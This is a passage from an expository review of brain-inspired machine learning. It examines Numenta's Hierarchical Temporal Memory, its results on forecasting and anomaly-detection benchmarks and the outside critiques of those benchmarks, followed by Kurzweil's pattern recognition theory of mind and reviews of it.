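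With one active cell per minicolumn, there are 32⁴⁰ ways of representing C, or about 10⁶⁰. If each minicolumn had only one cell, C would have a single representation and the network could not tell the two sequences apart. The network will run out of segments before it runs out of contexts. Hawkins and Ahmad estimate that a network with 32 cells per minicolumn can store about 320,000 transitions if each cell recognises 200 patterns.

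### From cells back to values

The temporal memory's prediction is a set of cells, which a user cannot read directly. For sequences of symbols, Cui and colleagues compared the predicted cells with the code for every symbol seen so far and chose the symbol whose code overlapped most. For numbers, they divided the range into 22 intervals and trained a single-layer network to calculate each interval's probability from the cells' activity.

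This last network is an ordinary statistical classifier that learns from its errors and is not claimed to imitate the brain. It can also do a substantial part of the predicting. The temporal memory's own rules predict only the next step, but one experiment required forecasts of half-hourly taxi passenger counts five steps ahead. The classifier therefore had to learn which later values tended to follow the present activity.

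### Why a few synapses are enough

A segment with 20 synapses samples only part of the pattern it has to recognise, so it could respond to other patterns by mistake, especially if it needs only 10 matches. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, calculated how often this would happen with random patterns.

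Take a string of 2,048 bits with 40 active, and a segment with synapses to 20 of the bits. On average, a random pattern will activate 20 × 40/2,048, or about 0.4, of the synapses. The chance that it activates at least 10 is

P = Σ C(20, b) · C(2028, 40 − b) / C(2048, 40), for b from 10 to 20

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first factor counts the ways to activate exactly b of the segment's 20 bits, and the second counts the ways to place the remaining active bits among the other 2,028. The denominator is the number of possible patterns. The term for exactly 10 matches is 3.86 × 10⁻¹³, and the term for 11 is already about 70 times smaller. The total is 3.9 × 10⁻¹³, or roughly 4 in 10 trillion.

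The result depends on size as well as sparseness. In each row of this table, the segment samples half of the active bits and needs half of its synapses to match.

| Bits | Active bits | Synapses | Matches needed | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 3,142 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 2,048 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 1 in 2.6 trillion |

A full network has about 8.4 million segments. Even if each had the chance of error in the last row, a random pattern would activate at least one of them only about three times in a million. In the temporal memory, the synapses come from individual cells, of which normally only 40 in 65,536 are active, so accidental matches are even rarer. During a burst, 1,280 cells are active and the chance per segment rises to about 1 in 800 billion.

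The margin lets the segment tolerate noise, so it still responds even if ten of the 20 cells it has learned fail to fire. But the calculation assumes random patterns, and real data is not random. The encoder is designed to give similar values similar codes, so a segment trained on one value may also respond to nearby values. Depending on the task, that can be useful generalisation or a mistake. The tiny probabilities above do not measure how well the network distinguishes similar inputs.

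Sparseness also lets the network make several predictions at once. With ten unrelated predictions, about 18% of minicolumns contain a cell in the predictive state. Of the 40 minicolumns that an unexpected input activates, about seven will be among these by chance. The other 33 will burst, which still shows clearly that the input was unexpected. With 80 predictions, only about eight would burst.

Ahmad and Hawkins cite recordings from the cortex as motivation for these codes, but the mathematics does not depend on the brain. They used techniques from the analysis of Bloom filters, a compact way for software to check whether an item belongs to a set.

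### The neuroscience behind the cell

Most artificial networks use units that add up all their weighted inputs. Hawkins and Ahmad argue that this leaves out something important about pyramidal neurons, the most common excitatory cells in the neocortex. Each has thousands of synapses, most of them far from the cell body, where a single synapse has little effect. For years, the purpose of these distant synapses was unclear.

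Experiments have partly answered the question by showing that dendrites are active. When roughly 8 to 20 synapses close together on a branch receive signals at the same time, they can set off an NMDA spike, a local electrical event named after a type of receptor. The spike moves the cell body closer to firing, usually without making it fire. These findings, from other laboratories, match HTM's segments and thresholds well. Other researchers had already proposed that each branch acts as an independent pattern detector. Hawkins and Ahmad calculate that a neuron with 6,000 synapses could recognise about 300 patterns if it used 20 synapses for each.

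They added the interpretation that the signal from a distant branch is a prediction. In their theory, a neuron that has received such a signal fires slightly earlier than its neighbours and silences them. Recordings show sparser activity when an animal receives natural or predictable input, as the theory requires. This is only moderate support, because less activity would also be expected under theories in which feedback cancels expected input. A more distinctive test would be whether surprising input activates the cells of a minicolumn together while expected input does not. In 2016 Hawkins and Ahmad listed this among the predictions still to be tested.

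The theory also has a gap much like the one left by weight sharing in the neocognitron. All the cells in a minicolumn must learn to respond to the same input, which seems to require that they excite one another during learning. Yet they must inhibit one another when one of them has made a correct prediction. Hawkins and Ahmad had no specific proposal for how cells could do both. The software avoids the problem by giving each minicolumn a single shared dendrite for its input, which Numenta acknowledged has no equivalent in biology. *HTMRL* (2020), a paper that applies HTM to learning from rewards, describes "strict biological plausibility" as one of the method's core aspects, which is hard to accept given the shared dendrite.

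Another weak point is that HTM learns by growing synapses, which its software can do in a single step but an adult brain can take hours to do. Bouhadjar, Wouters and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons*, found the original method of forming synapses difficult to reconcile with biology. They rebuilt the temporal memory with 2,100 excitatory neurons that communicate by timed spikes, and replaced its learning rule with one that depends on spike timing and limits each neuron's growth. Their network learned overlapping sequences like ABCD and XBCY, so the basic mechanism does not depend on Numenta's simplifications. This makes the mechanism more plausible as a model of the cortex, but it is little evidence that the cortex works this way.

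Their version also includes real time, whereas the original HTM represents the order of events but not the intervals between them. In the spiking network, the predictive signal lasts 60 milliseconds by default, so it fades if the next element arrives much later. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (Bennett, 2020) lists learning sequences with delays among the things that HTM and rival theories had not explained.

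Even if the theory of dendrites is right, an engineer may not need it. Hawkins and Ahmad concede that a circuit of standard units could conceivably do everything their neuron does. They prefer their neuron because they consider it simpler and closer to biology. For a practical system, simplicity matters more than closeness to biology.

### The missing hierarchy

The white paper describes hierarchy as a core principle of HTM and explains how regions could form one. Each region would pass on both its active cells and its predictive cells, with predictions reaching several steps ahead. Suppose a region receives the melody ABCDEFG and always predicts the next four notes. After B, its output represents B, C, D, E and F. After C, it represents C, D, E, F and G, so only a fifth of the output has changed even though the note is different. The region above would receive a more stable signal, much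 as in Hawkins's earlier idea of passing up a "name" for a tune.

The published sequence model has no such arrangement. Cui and colleagues "only consider a single region and ignore feedback connections". A book on the method, *The Cortical Learning Algorithm*, likewise describes it as a mechanism for a single layer in a single region of the neocortex. First-generation HTM was a tree of nodes, whereas the second generation models neurons in more detail but lacks the hierarchy that the "H" in HTM stands for.

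Numenta's defence was that many useful problems need only one region. Predicting a website visitor's next click, for example, depends on the order of clicks and involves little spatial hierarchy. This is reasonable for such tasks, but success on them cannot support the claim that intelligence depends on recognising parts before wholes. Some users tried to stack regions themselves. In a forum discussion, *HTM hierarchy as implemented by numenta*, one reported that extra levels soon stopped being useful because each changed more slowly than the one below. This informal report covers only one person's design, so it does not show that a better hierarchy would fail.

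Using a single region also makes the network sensitive to errors in the input. Suppose the network has learned both sequences and receives AQCD, where Q is a random symbol in place of B. The network has not predicted C, so the columns for C burst. It then predicts both D and Y, because the wrong symbol has erased the information that the sequence began with A. Cui and colleagues acknowledged this sensitivity and suggested addressing it with a hierarchy that works over longer periods.

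Hawkins and Ahmad had described how feedback could provide that memory. A higher region would send a steady signal representing the sequence ABCD to a separate set of dendrites, putting B′, C′ and D′ into the predictive state all at once. C would then activate only C′, even after Q, and the network would still predict D. Their simulation left out the synapses this would require.

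## Tests of HTM on data streams and its commercial record since 2012

Second-generation HTM is particularly well suited to the commercial job of monitoring a stream of numbers, such as the load on a server, and raising an alarm when the stream behaves unusually. It learns from each record as it arrives, so the customer doesn't need a specialist to retrain it. Numenta built a product on this idea, Grok, which it introduced in 2012 as a prediction service and later narrowed to monitoring servers on Amazon's cloud. In 2015 Numenta licensed Grok to Avik Partners and concentrated on research. Cortical.io, a partner company in Vienna, applied sparse distributed representations to text, so that words used in similar contexts share active bits.

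There is little public evidence of how well these products served their customers. In *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, Lavin and Ahmad (2015) write that HTM had proved useful for monitoring servers, tracking locations, and following stock trading and social media, but the source they cite is Numenta's own page of applications. They add that companies had used Numenta's open-source code (released under the AGPL). None of this shows whether a customer would have done better with another method, so the case for HTM rests mainly on published tests.

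### Taxi passengers

Cui and colleagues tested HTM on the number of taxi passengers in New York during each half hour of the year starting in July 2014. The systems had to predict this number 2.5 hours ahead. HTM and its main competitor also received the time of day and the day of the week with each count.

That competitor was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Small sets of weights called gates control how much old memory it keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it passes on. Backpropagation trains all the weights. Cui and colleagues gave their LSTM 20 memory units and retrained it every week on the latest 1,000, 3,000 or 6,000 records. They also tested ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, and other kinds of network. They tuned the networks by hand, tuned ARIMA with standard software, and kept HTM's settings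 from their experiments on artificial sequences.

The error measure was the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the true counts. Predictions of 11,000 and 19,000 for true counts of 10,000 and 20,000 would give 2,000/30,000, or 6.7%. HTM and the LSTM did about equally well, and much better than ARIMA. The paper shows the errors only in charts, but the figures for the same test in *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction* (Struye and Latré, 2020) correspond to 8.1% for HTM and 8.2% for the LSTM. Using the count from the same time on the previous day as the prediction gives an error of 17.8%.

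Cui and colleagues then changed the pattern partway through. From 1 April 2015, they lowered the weekday counts between 7 and 11 a.m. by 20% and raised those between 9 and 11 p.m. by 20%. Both systems' predictions immediately got worse. HTM's error came back down in about two weeks, while the LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

Some of the LSTM's slowness came from how the researchers retrained it. Two weeks after the data changed, only 672 new records had arrived, so an LSTM retrained on the latest 6,000 records was still learning from a set that was 89% out of date. With 3,000 records, the figure was 78%. HTM is convenient because it doesn't need a buffer of past records for retraining, but the test doesn't show that LSTMs in general adapt slowly.

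On artificial sequences, HTM was the only system that both learned to predict perfectly and recovered quickly when the sequences changed. Each system had to predict the last symbol of sequences that shared their middle parts, as ABCD and XBCY do, with a random symbol between one sequence and the next. An LSTM that retrained on the latest 9,000 symbols also learned to predict perfectly, but it took a long time to recover after the researchers swapped the endings. Another LSTM, which updated its weights after every symbol, recovered quickly but never reached perfect accuracy.

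HTM also withstood damage better than the other networks. Removing up to 30% of its cells had no effect on its accuracy, while theirs fell rapidly after small losses. On a standard test of learning an artificial grammar, the LSTM scored 100% and HTM scored 98.4%.

### The Antwerp re-run

Jakob Struye and Steven Latré, of the University of Antwerp, repeated the taxi test and found that both systems had received information they should not have had. HTM's classifier had learned from counts that were not yet available when it made its predictions. Cui and colleagues had scaled the LSTM's data using the average and spread of the whole year. Correcting these mistakes made little difference to either system.

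A third, more important problem was that the LSTM started predicting with an empty memory after each weekly retraining, so its first predictions were erratic. Struye and Latré fixed this by feeding the earlier records back in before it resumed predicting. They also trained it on the same kind of error that the test measured, kept its old weights when retraining, and retrained it less often. These changes cut its error by 24%, before any search for better settings. The LSTM in the original comparison was evidently a weak baseline, even though Cui and colleagues had made some effort to tune it.

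Struye and Latré then tried at least 1,000 random combinations of settings for each way of presenting the data. They also tested a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Their attempts to tune HTM did not improve it. The table gives each system's error as a fraction of the error from repeating the previous day's count, so lower is better. The errors in the two columns are measured from different starting points in the data.

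| System | Error from record 5,500 | Error from record 10,000 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTM, complete | 0.515 | 0.460 | 276 |
| HTM without temporal memory | 0.478 | 0.417 | 72 |
| LSTM, one record at a time | 0.377 | 0.350 | 2,679 |
| LSTM, 75 records at once | 0.324 | 0.304 | 483 |
| LSTM, tuned for speed | 0.331 | 0.312 | 50 |
| GRU, 75 records at once | 0.331 | 0.309 | 601 |
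| Feedforward network based on the LSTM | 0.324 | 0.305 | 37% faster than its LSTM |
| Feedforward network based on HTM | 0.444 | 0.399 | 515 |

The best LSTM's error was 32% lower than the best HTM's. It took longer to run than HTM, but the version tuned for speed took less time and its error was still 31% lower than HTM's. These percentages come from the first column, which slightly favors the LSTM because Struye and Latré chose its settings by its results on records 5,500 to 7,500. In the second column, which leaves those records out, the best LSTM's error is still 27% lower.

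More surprisingly, HTM got better when Struye and Latré switched off its temporal memory, the part that learns sequences. This was a direct ablation of the main idea taken from the brain:

| Spatial pooler | Temporal memory | Error from record 10,000 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.460 | 276 |
| On | On, with extra training beforehand | 0.439 | 816 |
| On | Off | 0.417 | 72 |
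| Off | On | 0.719 | 511 |
| Off | Off | 0.660 | 24 |

The spatial pooler was clearly useful. The temporal memory took most of the running time and made the predictions worse, even after extra training.

Struye and Latré found that the LSTM did not need its memory either. The best version received the latest 75 records, or 37.5 hours of data, as separate inputs, and started each prediction with an empty memory. They therefore replaced it with an ordinary feedforward network, which carries nothing from one prediction to the next, and got almost the same error. They built another feedforward network to imitate HTM without its temporal memory, and it beat every version of HTM in the second column.

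A system given the day and time can do well on this benchmark by recalling the usual count for, say, 8 o'clock on a Monday morning and adjusting for the latest count. It does not need to distinguish between long sequences that share a middle part, which is what HTM's temporal memory is for. The tie between HTM and the LSTM in the original study was therefore not evidence that HTM's account of sequence learning was good. The ablation also does not show that the temporal memory is useless on other tasks, since the artificial sequences did require it.

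But the simplicity of the benchmark doesn't fully explain HTM's higher error. When Struye and Latré removed the time of day and the day of the week from the inputs, the best LSTM had an error of 0.364, lower than any HTM that was given them. The past counts evidently contain a lot of information about future counts that the temporal memory failed to extract. One plausible reason is that the counts never repeat exactly, so the temporal memory rarely receives the same sequence of codes twice. It also learns to predict only the next step, while the test required predictions five steps ahead.

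In the same experiment, HTM had an error of 1.93, nearly twice that of repeating the previous day's count. Struye and Latré conclude that HTM cannot find a daily pattern without time stamps. However, the error they report is for HTM with its temporal memory switched off. This version could use only the current count, and a count of 15,000 could mean that traffic is rising in the morning or falling at night. No system could do well with so little information, so the result does not show how the complete HTM would perform.

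The evidence for HTM's continuous learning was stronger. Struye and Latré also predicted the number of comments per hour on Reddit, which grew from a few hundred in 2007 to more than 50,000 in 2015. The LSTM that had done best on the taxi data failed, with an error of 0.948, because they had scaled its input using only the first 5,000 records. With no change except more output intervals, HTM had an error of 0.541. It kept adjusting as the numbers grew, as Numenta had said it would. Rescaling the data in short windows reduced the LSTM's error to 0.311. HTM's advantage is that it adapts without an engineer having to notice the trend, though one who did could easily get better results with an LSTM.

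Even this success may owe little to HTM's brain-inspired design. Struye and Latré say that they applied their best-performing predictors to the Reddit data, which for HTM would mean the version without the temporal memory. That version has only the spatial pooler and the ordinary statistical classifier. Both learn continuously, and the experiment does not separate their contributions.

Another outside test was more favorable to HTM. *An evaluation of HTM and LSTM for short-term arterial traffic flow prediction* compares the two on traffic data from main roads in Adelaide, Australia, and concludes that HTM performs about as well as the LSTM. The LSTMs were a meaningful baseline, since they outperformed earlier uses of deep learning for this kind of forecast. HTM may therefore be competitive on some streams, but the comparison doesn't show which of its parts account for its performance.

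### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

Numenta's business had more to do with raising alarms about unusual data than with forecasting. Its detector compares each new value with HTM's predictions for it and gives the value a score from 0, if one of the predictions was exactly right, to 1, if the value was completely unexpected. The detector then uses ordinary statistics, which are not part of the theory of the cortex, to compare this score with the stream's recent scores, and it raises an alarm only if the score is unusually high. A score of 0.6 would stand out in a stream that usually scores 0.1, but not in a noisy one that usually scores 0.5.

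In 2015 Numenta published a test for such detectors, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark. It has 58 files with 365,551 records in total, each containing a time and a single number. Most come from real sources, such as servers, industrial machines and social media, and some are artificial. People labelled the anomalies by hand, following written rules. A detector must process each file in order without looking ahead, and the first 15% of the file is a trial period that is not scored.

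The scoring rewards early alarms. Lavin and Ahmad put a window around every labelled anomaly. The windows in a file together cover 10% of its length, so in a file of 4,000 records with two anomalies, each window is 200 records long. Only the first alarm in a window counts, and its value depends on its position y:

value = 2/(1 + e^(5y)) − 1

Here y is negative inside the window, zero at its end and positive after it. An alarm near the start of the window scores almost 1, and the score falls to 0 at the end. Later alarms count as false and score below 0, down to −1. A detector also loses points for missing an anomaly.

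Lavin and Ahmad give an example with one early detection, worth 0.9999, and three false alarms, worth −1, −0.8093 and −1. The total is 0.6909, which implies that the standard scoring gives false alarms a weight of 0.11:

0.9999 − 0.11 × (1 + 0.8093 + 1) = 0.6909

At this weight, one early detection offsets about nine false alarms. Of the two other sets of weights, one penalises false alarms more heavily and the other missed anomalies. The benchmark then rescales the total so that a detector that never raises an alarm gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

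| Detector | Standard | Fewer false alarms | Fewer missed anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTM | 64.7 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| Twitter's detector | 47.1 | 33.6 | 53.5 |
| Etsy's Skyline | 35.7 | 27.1 | 44.5 |
| Random scores | 16.8 | 5.8 | 25.9 |

Twitter's detector allows for seasonal patterns and trends, then applies a statistical test for outliers. Skyline, from the online marketplace Etsy, takes a vote among simple tests, such as distance from a moving average. HTM beat both by a wide margin and raised the fewest alarms, 387 against 612 and 1,161. In the temperature record of an industrial machine, only HTM detected a subtle change that preceded a catastrophic failure. In a server's workload record, HTM and Skyline adjusted to a lasting change, but Twitter's detector kept raising alarms for several days. Skyline adjusted fastest, so continuous adaptation does not require a model of the cortex.

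The comparison has weaknesses. Numenta chose the data, wrote the scoring rules and developed the winning detector. Its only competitors were two free tools from websites. The benchmark's software also picks the alarm threshold that gives each detector its highest score on the full dataset, which is why even a detector that outputs random scores gets 16.8 points. This makes every detector's score optimistic. Numenta's follow-up, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016), added more competitors, including one that looks for abrupt changes in a stream's statistics.

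To its credit, Numenta published the data and code, so others could examine what produced the scores. In *Attempting the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* (2016), fxai, a developer of HTM software, reports that an HTM could match the best result so far while learning only which value tends to follow which. Taking earlier values into account did not help. He suspected that readings at regular intervals do not form meaningful sequences, so he tried moving HTM on a step only when the value had changed enough. This improved the results somewhat, but the longer context still did not help. This is one developer's blog post, but the Antwerp researchers later found much the same with the taxi data. In both cases, HTM did at least as well without using longer context, the ability that sets its temporal memory apart.

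### Four flaws

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argue that researchers should stop using Numenta's data, along with collections from Yahoo, NASA and others. They describe four flaws:

- Many problems are trivial, in the sense that one line of simple code solves them.
- Some files contain far more anomalies than real data would. In a few of NASA's, a single anomaly covers more than half of the test data.
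- Some labels are wrong.
- Anomalies tend to come near the end of a file, often because the machine then broke down, so a program can do well by always choosing the last record. Wu and Keogh show this for Yahoo's data.

Wu and Keogh's examples from Numenta concern the first and third flaws. In one artificial file, spikes in the data become more frequent. A detector can catch this by calculating the standard deviation of every five neighbouring records and raising an alarm whenever it exceeds 10. Wu and Keogh say that most of Numenta's files are about this easy, although they give a full count only for Yahoo's, where simple formulas solved 316 of 367.

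Wu and Keogh illustrate the labelling problem with the New York taxi data, which Numenta also used in its benchmark. The file runs from July 2014 to January 2015 and has five labelled anomalies: the New York marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. According to Wu and Keogh, the anomaly attributed to the marathon was caused by the clocks changing that day. They also found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury decided not to indict police officers over Eric Garner's death. A detector that found several of these events but missed the labelled five would score very poorly, even though the events it found were equally valid anomalies.

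The scoring windows make this file even less reliable. It has about 10,300 half-hourly records, so each of the five windows lasts a little over four days. An alarm two days before Thanksgiving counts as an early detection, though it may have nothing to do with the holiday. Lavin and Ahmad found that halving or doubling the windows barely changed the final scores, but that does not show that such an alarm is related to the holiday.

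The triviality argument is less damaging to Numenta than it first appears. Wu and Keogh wrote their one-line solutions after looking at the data and could choose a different formula and threshold for each file, which they acknowledge takes human ingenuity. Numenta's rules require a detector to use the same settings for all 58 files. Files that are easy individually can still be hard for a single automatic method, and the scores in the table, all far below 100, suggest that these were. The objection about wrong labels is harder to answer, because they affect every detector's score by an unknown amount.

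Numenta doesn't seem to have published a reply. Other researchers responded by building larger collections and testing many methods under the same conditions, as in *TAB* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

### HTM among sixty detectors

The most useful outside ranking of HTM is in *Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Schmidl, Wenig and Papenbrock, 2022). Partly in response to Wu and Keogh, they collected 158 methods and tested 71 of them, including HTM, on 967 datasets. According to the project's website, TimeEval, the tests used HTM's original code, not a reimplementation.

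TimeEval's *Experiment result analysis on the GutenTAG datasets* gives detailed results for 60 of the methods on artificial data, in which the researchers placed anomalies at known positions. The measure is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen anomalous record higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Rank of 60 | Method | Average score |
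|---|---|---|
| 1 | LSTM-AD, an LSTM that predicts the stream | 0.966 |
| 2 | Subsequence LOF, which compares short stretches with similar ones | 0.942 |
| 9 | Left STAMPi, which compares each stretch with earlier ones | 0.880 |
| 13 | k-Means, which sorts stretches into clusters | 0.873 |
| 23 | ARIMA | 0.817 |
| 34 | HTM | 0.671 |
| 49 | Twitter's detector | 0.559 |

HTM again beat Twitter's detector, replicating that part of Numenta's result on data that Numenta had not chosen. But it ranked in the lower half, well behind simple methods unrelated to the brain. LSTM-AD's first place is doubtful because it finished on fewer than half of the datasets. HTM completed all 163 series it was able to process, taking about nine milliseconds per record, which is fast enough for most streams.

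The ranking is somewhat unfair to HTM as a real-time detector, because many of its competitors could examine the whole series before scoring any of it, while HTM scored each record as it arrived. The measure also gave no credit for early detection. However, Left STAMPi scored 0.880 under a similar restriction, comparing each stretch of the series only with what came before.

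## Kurzweil's pattern recognition theory of mind, 2012 to 2018

Ray Kurzweil, like Hawkins, wanted to explain intelligence in general. He had built a machine that read printed text aloud and founded a company that made speech recognisers. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he argued that the whole neocortex runs one algorithm, hierarchical pattern recognition, and that engineers already knew enough about it to build something equivalent. He called this the pattern recognition theory of mind. In O'Keefe's interview *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), he acknowledged that much of neuroscience assumes different regions use different algorithms.

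Kurzweil put the number of pattern recognisers in the neocortex at about 300 million. He started from half a million cortical columns of 60,000 neurons each, or 30 billion neurons, and divided by the roughly 100 neurons he thought made up one recogniser. Azevedo and colleagues had estimated in 2009 that the human cerebral cortex has only about 16 billion neurons, which would give 160 million recognisers. Nobody had counted actual recognisers, though the theory doesn't depend on the exact figure. The best support for a unit of roughly this size came from slices of rat cortex, in which Perin, Berger and Markram (2011) found clusters of a few dozen closely connected neurons. They speculated that these were "Lego-like" building blocks of perception.

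### From strokes to a word

Each recogniser has several inputs, each weighted by how much it matters, and a threshold for the total. Its output is the "name" of the pattern, which a recogniser one level up can use as a single input. For example, an upright stroke and a loop activate the recogniser for P, and the outputs for P, E, A and R activate the one for PEAR.

Signals also travel down. When a word recogniser has received most of its letters, it lowers the threshold of the recogniser for the missing one. Other downward signals raise thresholds, making unlikely patterns harder to detect. The American Conservative's *Never Mind Humanity* gives the example of a smudged character, which the system is more likely to read as an E after "appl" than after "banan".

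Suppose the recogniser for E gives the upright stroke a weight of 0.4 and each of the three horizontal strokes 0.2, and its threshold is 0.9. If a smudge hides the bottom stroke, the total is 0.8 and the recogniser does not respond. After "appl", a signal from the recogniser for APPLE lowers the threshold to 0.7, so the E recogniser responds despite the smudge. At that threshold it would also respond to a clearly printed F, which is an E without the bottom stroke. People make the same kind of mistake when they proofread, which counts in the theory's favour as psychology. Fukushima's attention network had already used much the same mechanism, relaxing its criteria for expected features.

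In Kurzweil's theory, meaning comes from more levels of the same kind of recogniser. The recogniser for the written word "apple" connects to others that respond to the spoken word or the sight of the fruit, and far above these are recognisers for things like humour and irony. The theory is much less specific about these higher levels. Kurzweil gave no list of inputs for irony comparable to the list of strokes in an E.

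Kurzweil proposed that the cortex stores many copies of common patterns, and he considered this one of the main ways it recognises a pattern in its different forms. With 100 copies of each, 300 million recognisers could hold three million patterns. But storing variations separately takes a lot of capacity, and Maltoni had just identified a similar practice as the reason first-generation HTM scaled poorly.

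Kurzweil's *How to Make a Mind* (2013), an extract from the book, describes how a digital neocortex would learn. It would learn one or at most two levels at a time, building on levels that had already settled. Kurzweil would start it with networks already trained on speech, print and grammar, then have it read the same documents repeatedly, gaining a new level of concepts each time.

### A working model from speech recognition

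For a working counterpart, Kurzweil offered the hierarchical hidden Markov model, which he associated with his speech-recognition work in the 1980s and 1990s. An ordinary hidden Markov model assumes that a sequence of states nobody can observe produced the sequence that somebody did observe. If z stands for the hidden states and x for the observations, the probability of the observations is

P(x) = Σ Π P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | zₜ)

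The product is taken over the moments in time, and the sum over every possible path through the states. In speech, the states are sounds and the observations are short slices of the recording. Fine, Singer and Tishby formally defined the hierarchical version in 1998. In it, a state can itself be a smaller Markov model, which runs through its own states and then returns control to the level above.

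In an example two-level model, the upper level chooses between "pear" and "bear", and each word is a chain of sounds. "Pear" is P followed by AIR, and "bear" is B followed by AIR. The recording has three slices, a burst followed by two slices of vowel. After each slice, the current sound continues with probability 0.5; otherwise, the next sound begins or the word ends. P produces this burst with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. Each consonant produces a vowel slice with probability 0.1, and AIR does so with probability 0.8.

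"Pear" can produce the recording in two ways. If P lasts for one slice, the sounds match with probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, and multiplying by 0.5³ for the three choices to continue or move on gives 0.024. If P lasts for two slices, the result is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5³, or 0.003. The sum is 0.027. The same calculation for "bear" gives 0.054, so "bear" is twice as likely to produce the recording. The upper level then multiplies each word's figure by the probability that the word follows the previous one.

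| Previous word | Probability of "pear" before the sound | Probability of "bear" before the sound | "Pear" after the sound | "Bear" after the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ripe" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 18% |
| "brown" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 11% | 89% |

The probabilities from the upper level serve the same function as the lowered threshold in Kurzweil's description. This is a strength of the model, because it specifies how much weight to give context relative to evidence from the sound. The hierarchy itself adds less than it appears to, because an engineer can flatten a two-level model like this one into an ordinary hidden Markov model with more states and get the same answers.

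Kurzweil proposed setting the model's parameters with a genetic algorithm, which generates variants of a design, keeps those that perform best and combines them. Du Castel (2015), in *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind*, points out that a brain has to learn within one lifetime, not over generations as evolution does. The model therefore didn't explain how the cortex learns.

Neural networks were also overtaking hidden Markov models in speech recognition. Recognisers of the time commonly combined these models with Gaussian mixtures, which are statistical descriptions of how each sound varies. In November 2012, the month Kurzweil's book appeared, researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint review showing that deep neural networks modelled this variation much better than Gaussian mixtures did. On one test of telephone conversations, the change had cut the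 share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%. Recognisers at first kept the Markov models to handle timing. In 2015 Google's voice search switched to LSTM networks trained to find the timing themselves, and by 2019 Google's phones had a recogniser that used a single network to turn sound into letters.

Kurzweil's book showed little enthusiasm for neural networks. In an April 2013 interview that Knowen's *Ray Kurzweil* reproduces, he said he would call deep learning "hierarchical learning". The description is fair, but it makes the theory much less specific. If any layered network counts as an example, the success of layered networks is not evidence for recognisers with names, thresholds and downward signals.

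The history also complicates any claim that the brain inspired the method. Statisticians developed hidden Markov models in the 1960s, and engineers applied them to speech in the 1970s, because the mathematics was convenient. Kurzweil later argued that such methods are mathematically very similar to what evolution produced in the neocortex. Even if he was right, he would have drawn a theory of the brain from engineering. Colin McGinn, a philosopher at the University of Miami, remarked in a review excerpted in Berfrois' *Mind Out* that the supposed secret of thought closely resembled what Kurzweil had built for a living.

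### Marcus and Koch on the science

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, reviewed the book in *The New Yorker* in November 2012. He thought little about the theory was new except its name, since it resembled the neocognitron and, even more closely, Hawkins's HTM. He complained that Kurzweil made few testable predictions and passed over known alternatives. Marcus argued that a theory like this needed a working computer model, and that machines built on similar lines had often performed poorly.

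The complaint about predictions is largely right. Kurzweil relied heavily on thought experiments, such as asking readers to recite the alphabet backwards. This is hard, which suggests that people store memories in order, but almost any model that learns sequences in one direction would predict the same difficulty. A hierarchical theory can make more specific predictions, as George and Hawkins had shown with theirs about cell types in particular layers of the cortex. Kurzweil did predict a functioning artificial brain by 2029, but one built by some other method would confirm that forecast without testing his theory of the cortex.

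Marcus's criticisms about alternatives and performance were weaker. Kurzweil did discuss HTM and argued that his Markov models were better at detecting patterns, though he reported no test of the two on the same data. AlexNet's ImageNet win, weeks before the review appeared, is evidence against broad pessimism about the performance of layered recognisers. But AlexNet learned by backpropagation, so its win did not show that Kurzweil's proposed method worked.

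Danaylov (2012), in *Gary Marcus on AI*, interviewed Marcus about his view that the mind is a "kluge", a clumsy collection of parts. Kurzweil's main example of machine understanding was Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He greatly admired Watson and described it as hundreds of interacting subsystems. It therefore fits Marcus's view surprisingly well and is poor evidence that one repeated mechanism is enough.

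Christof Koch, chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, reviewed the book in *Science* in February 2013. According to passages in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*, he found that Kurzweil had mistaken the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, for cortex, and one kind of dendrite for axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. Koch accepted that data about the brain was growing exponentially but thought understanding was growing much more slowly. Basic questions that Hubel and Wiesel had asked about cortical circuits in 1962 were still unanswered. He also objected that brains consist of hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell with elaborate wiring rules, not billions of identical Lego blocks.

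The anatomical errors are embarrassing in a book about how the brain works, but they do not rule out a hierarchy of recognisers. The variety of cells is a more serious objection to the claim of a single algorithm, but it is not decisive, because a circuit made of many cell types could still repeat across the cortex. The strength of the objection depends on how much the mix of cells and their connections differ between regions, and the evidence on that is divided.

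Kurzweil had anticipated the argument from complexity. He wrote that a forest looks hopelessly complicated to someone who describes every branch, but that the principles of a forest are simpler than those of a tree. Similarly, he thought a single neuron was more complex than the overall design of the neocortex. He conceded that nobody fully understood the details of the cortical mechanism, but thought engineers knew enough about its functions to design algorithms that did the same job. This is a reasonable position for an engineer, but it means that a successful machine would not show that the brain uses the same algorithm.

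### McGinn on recognition and thought

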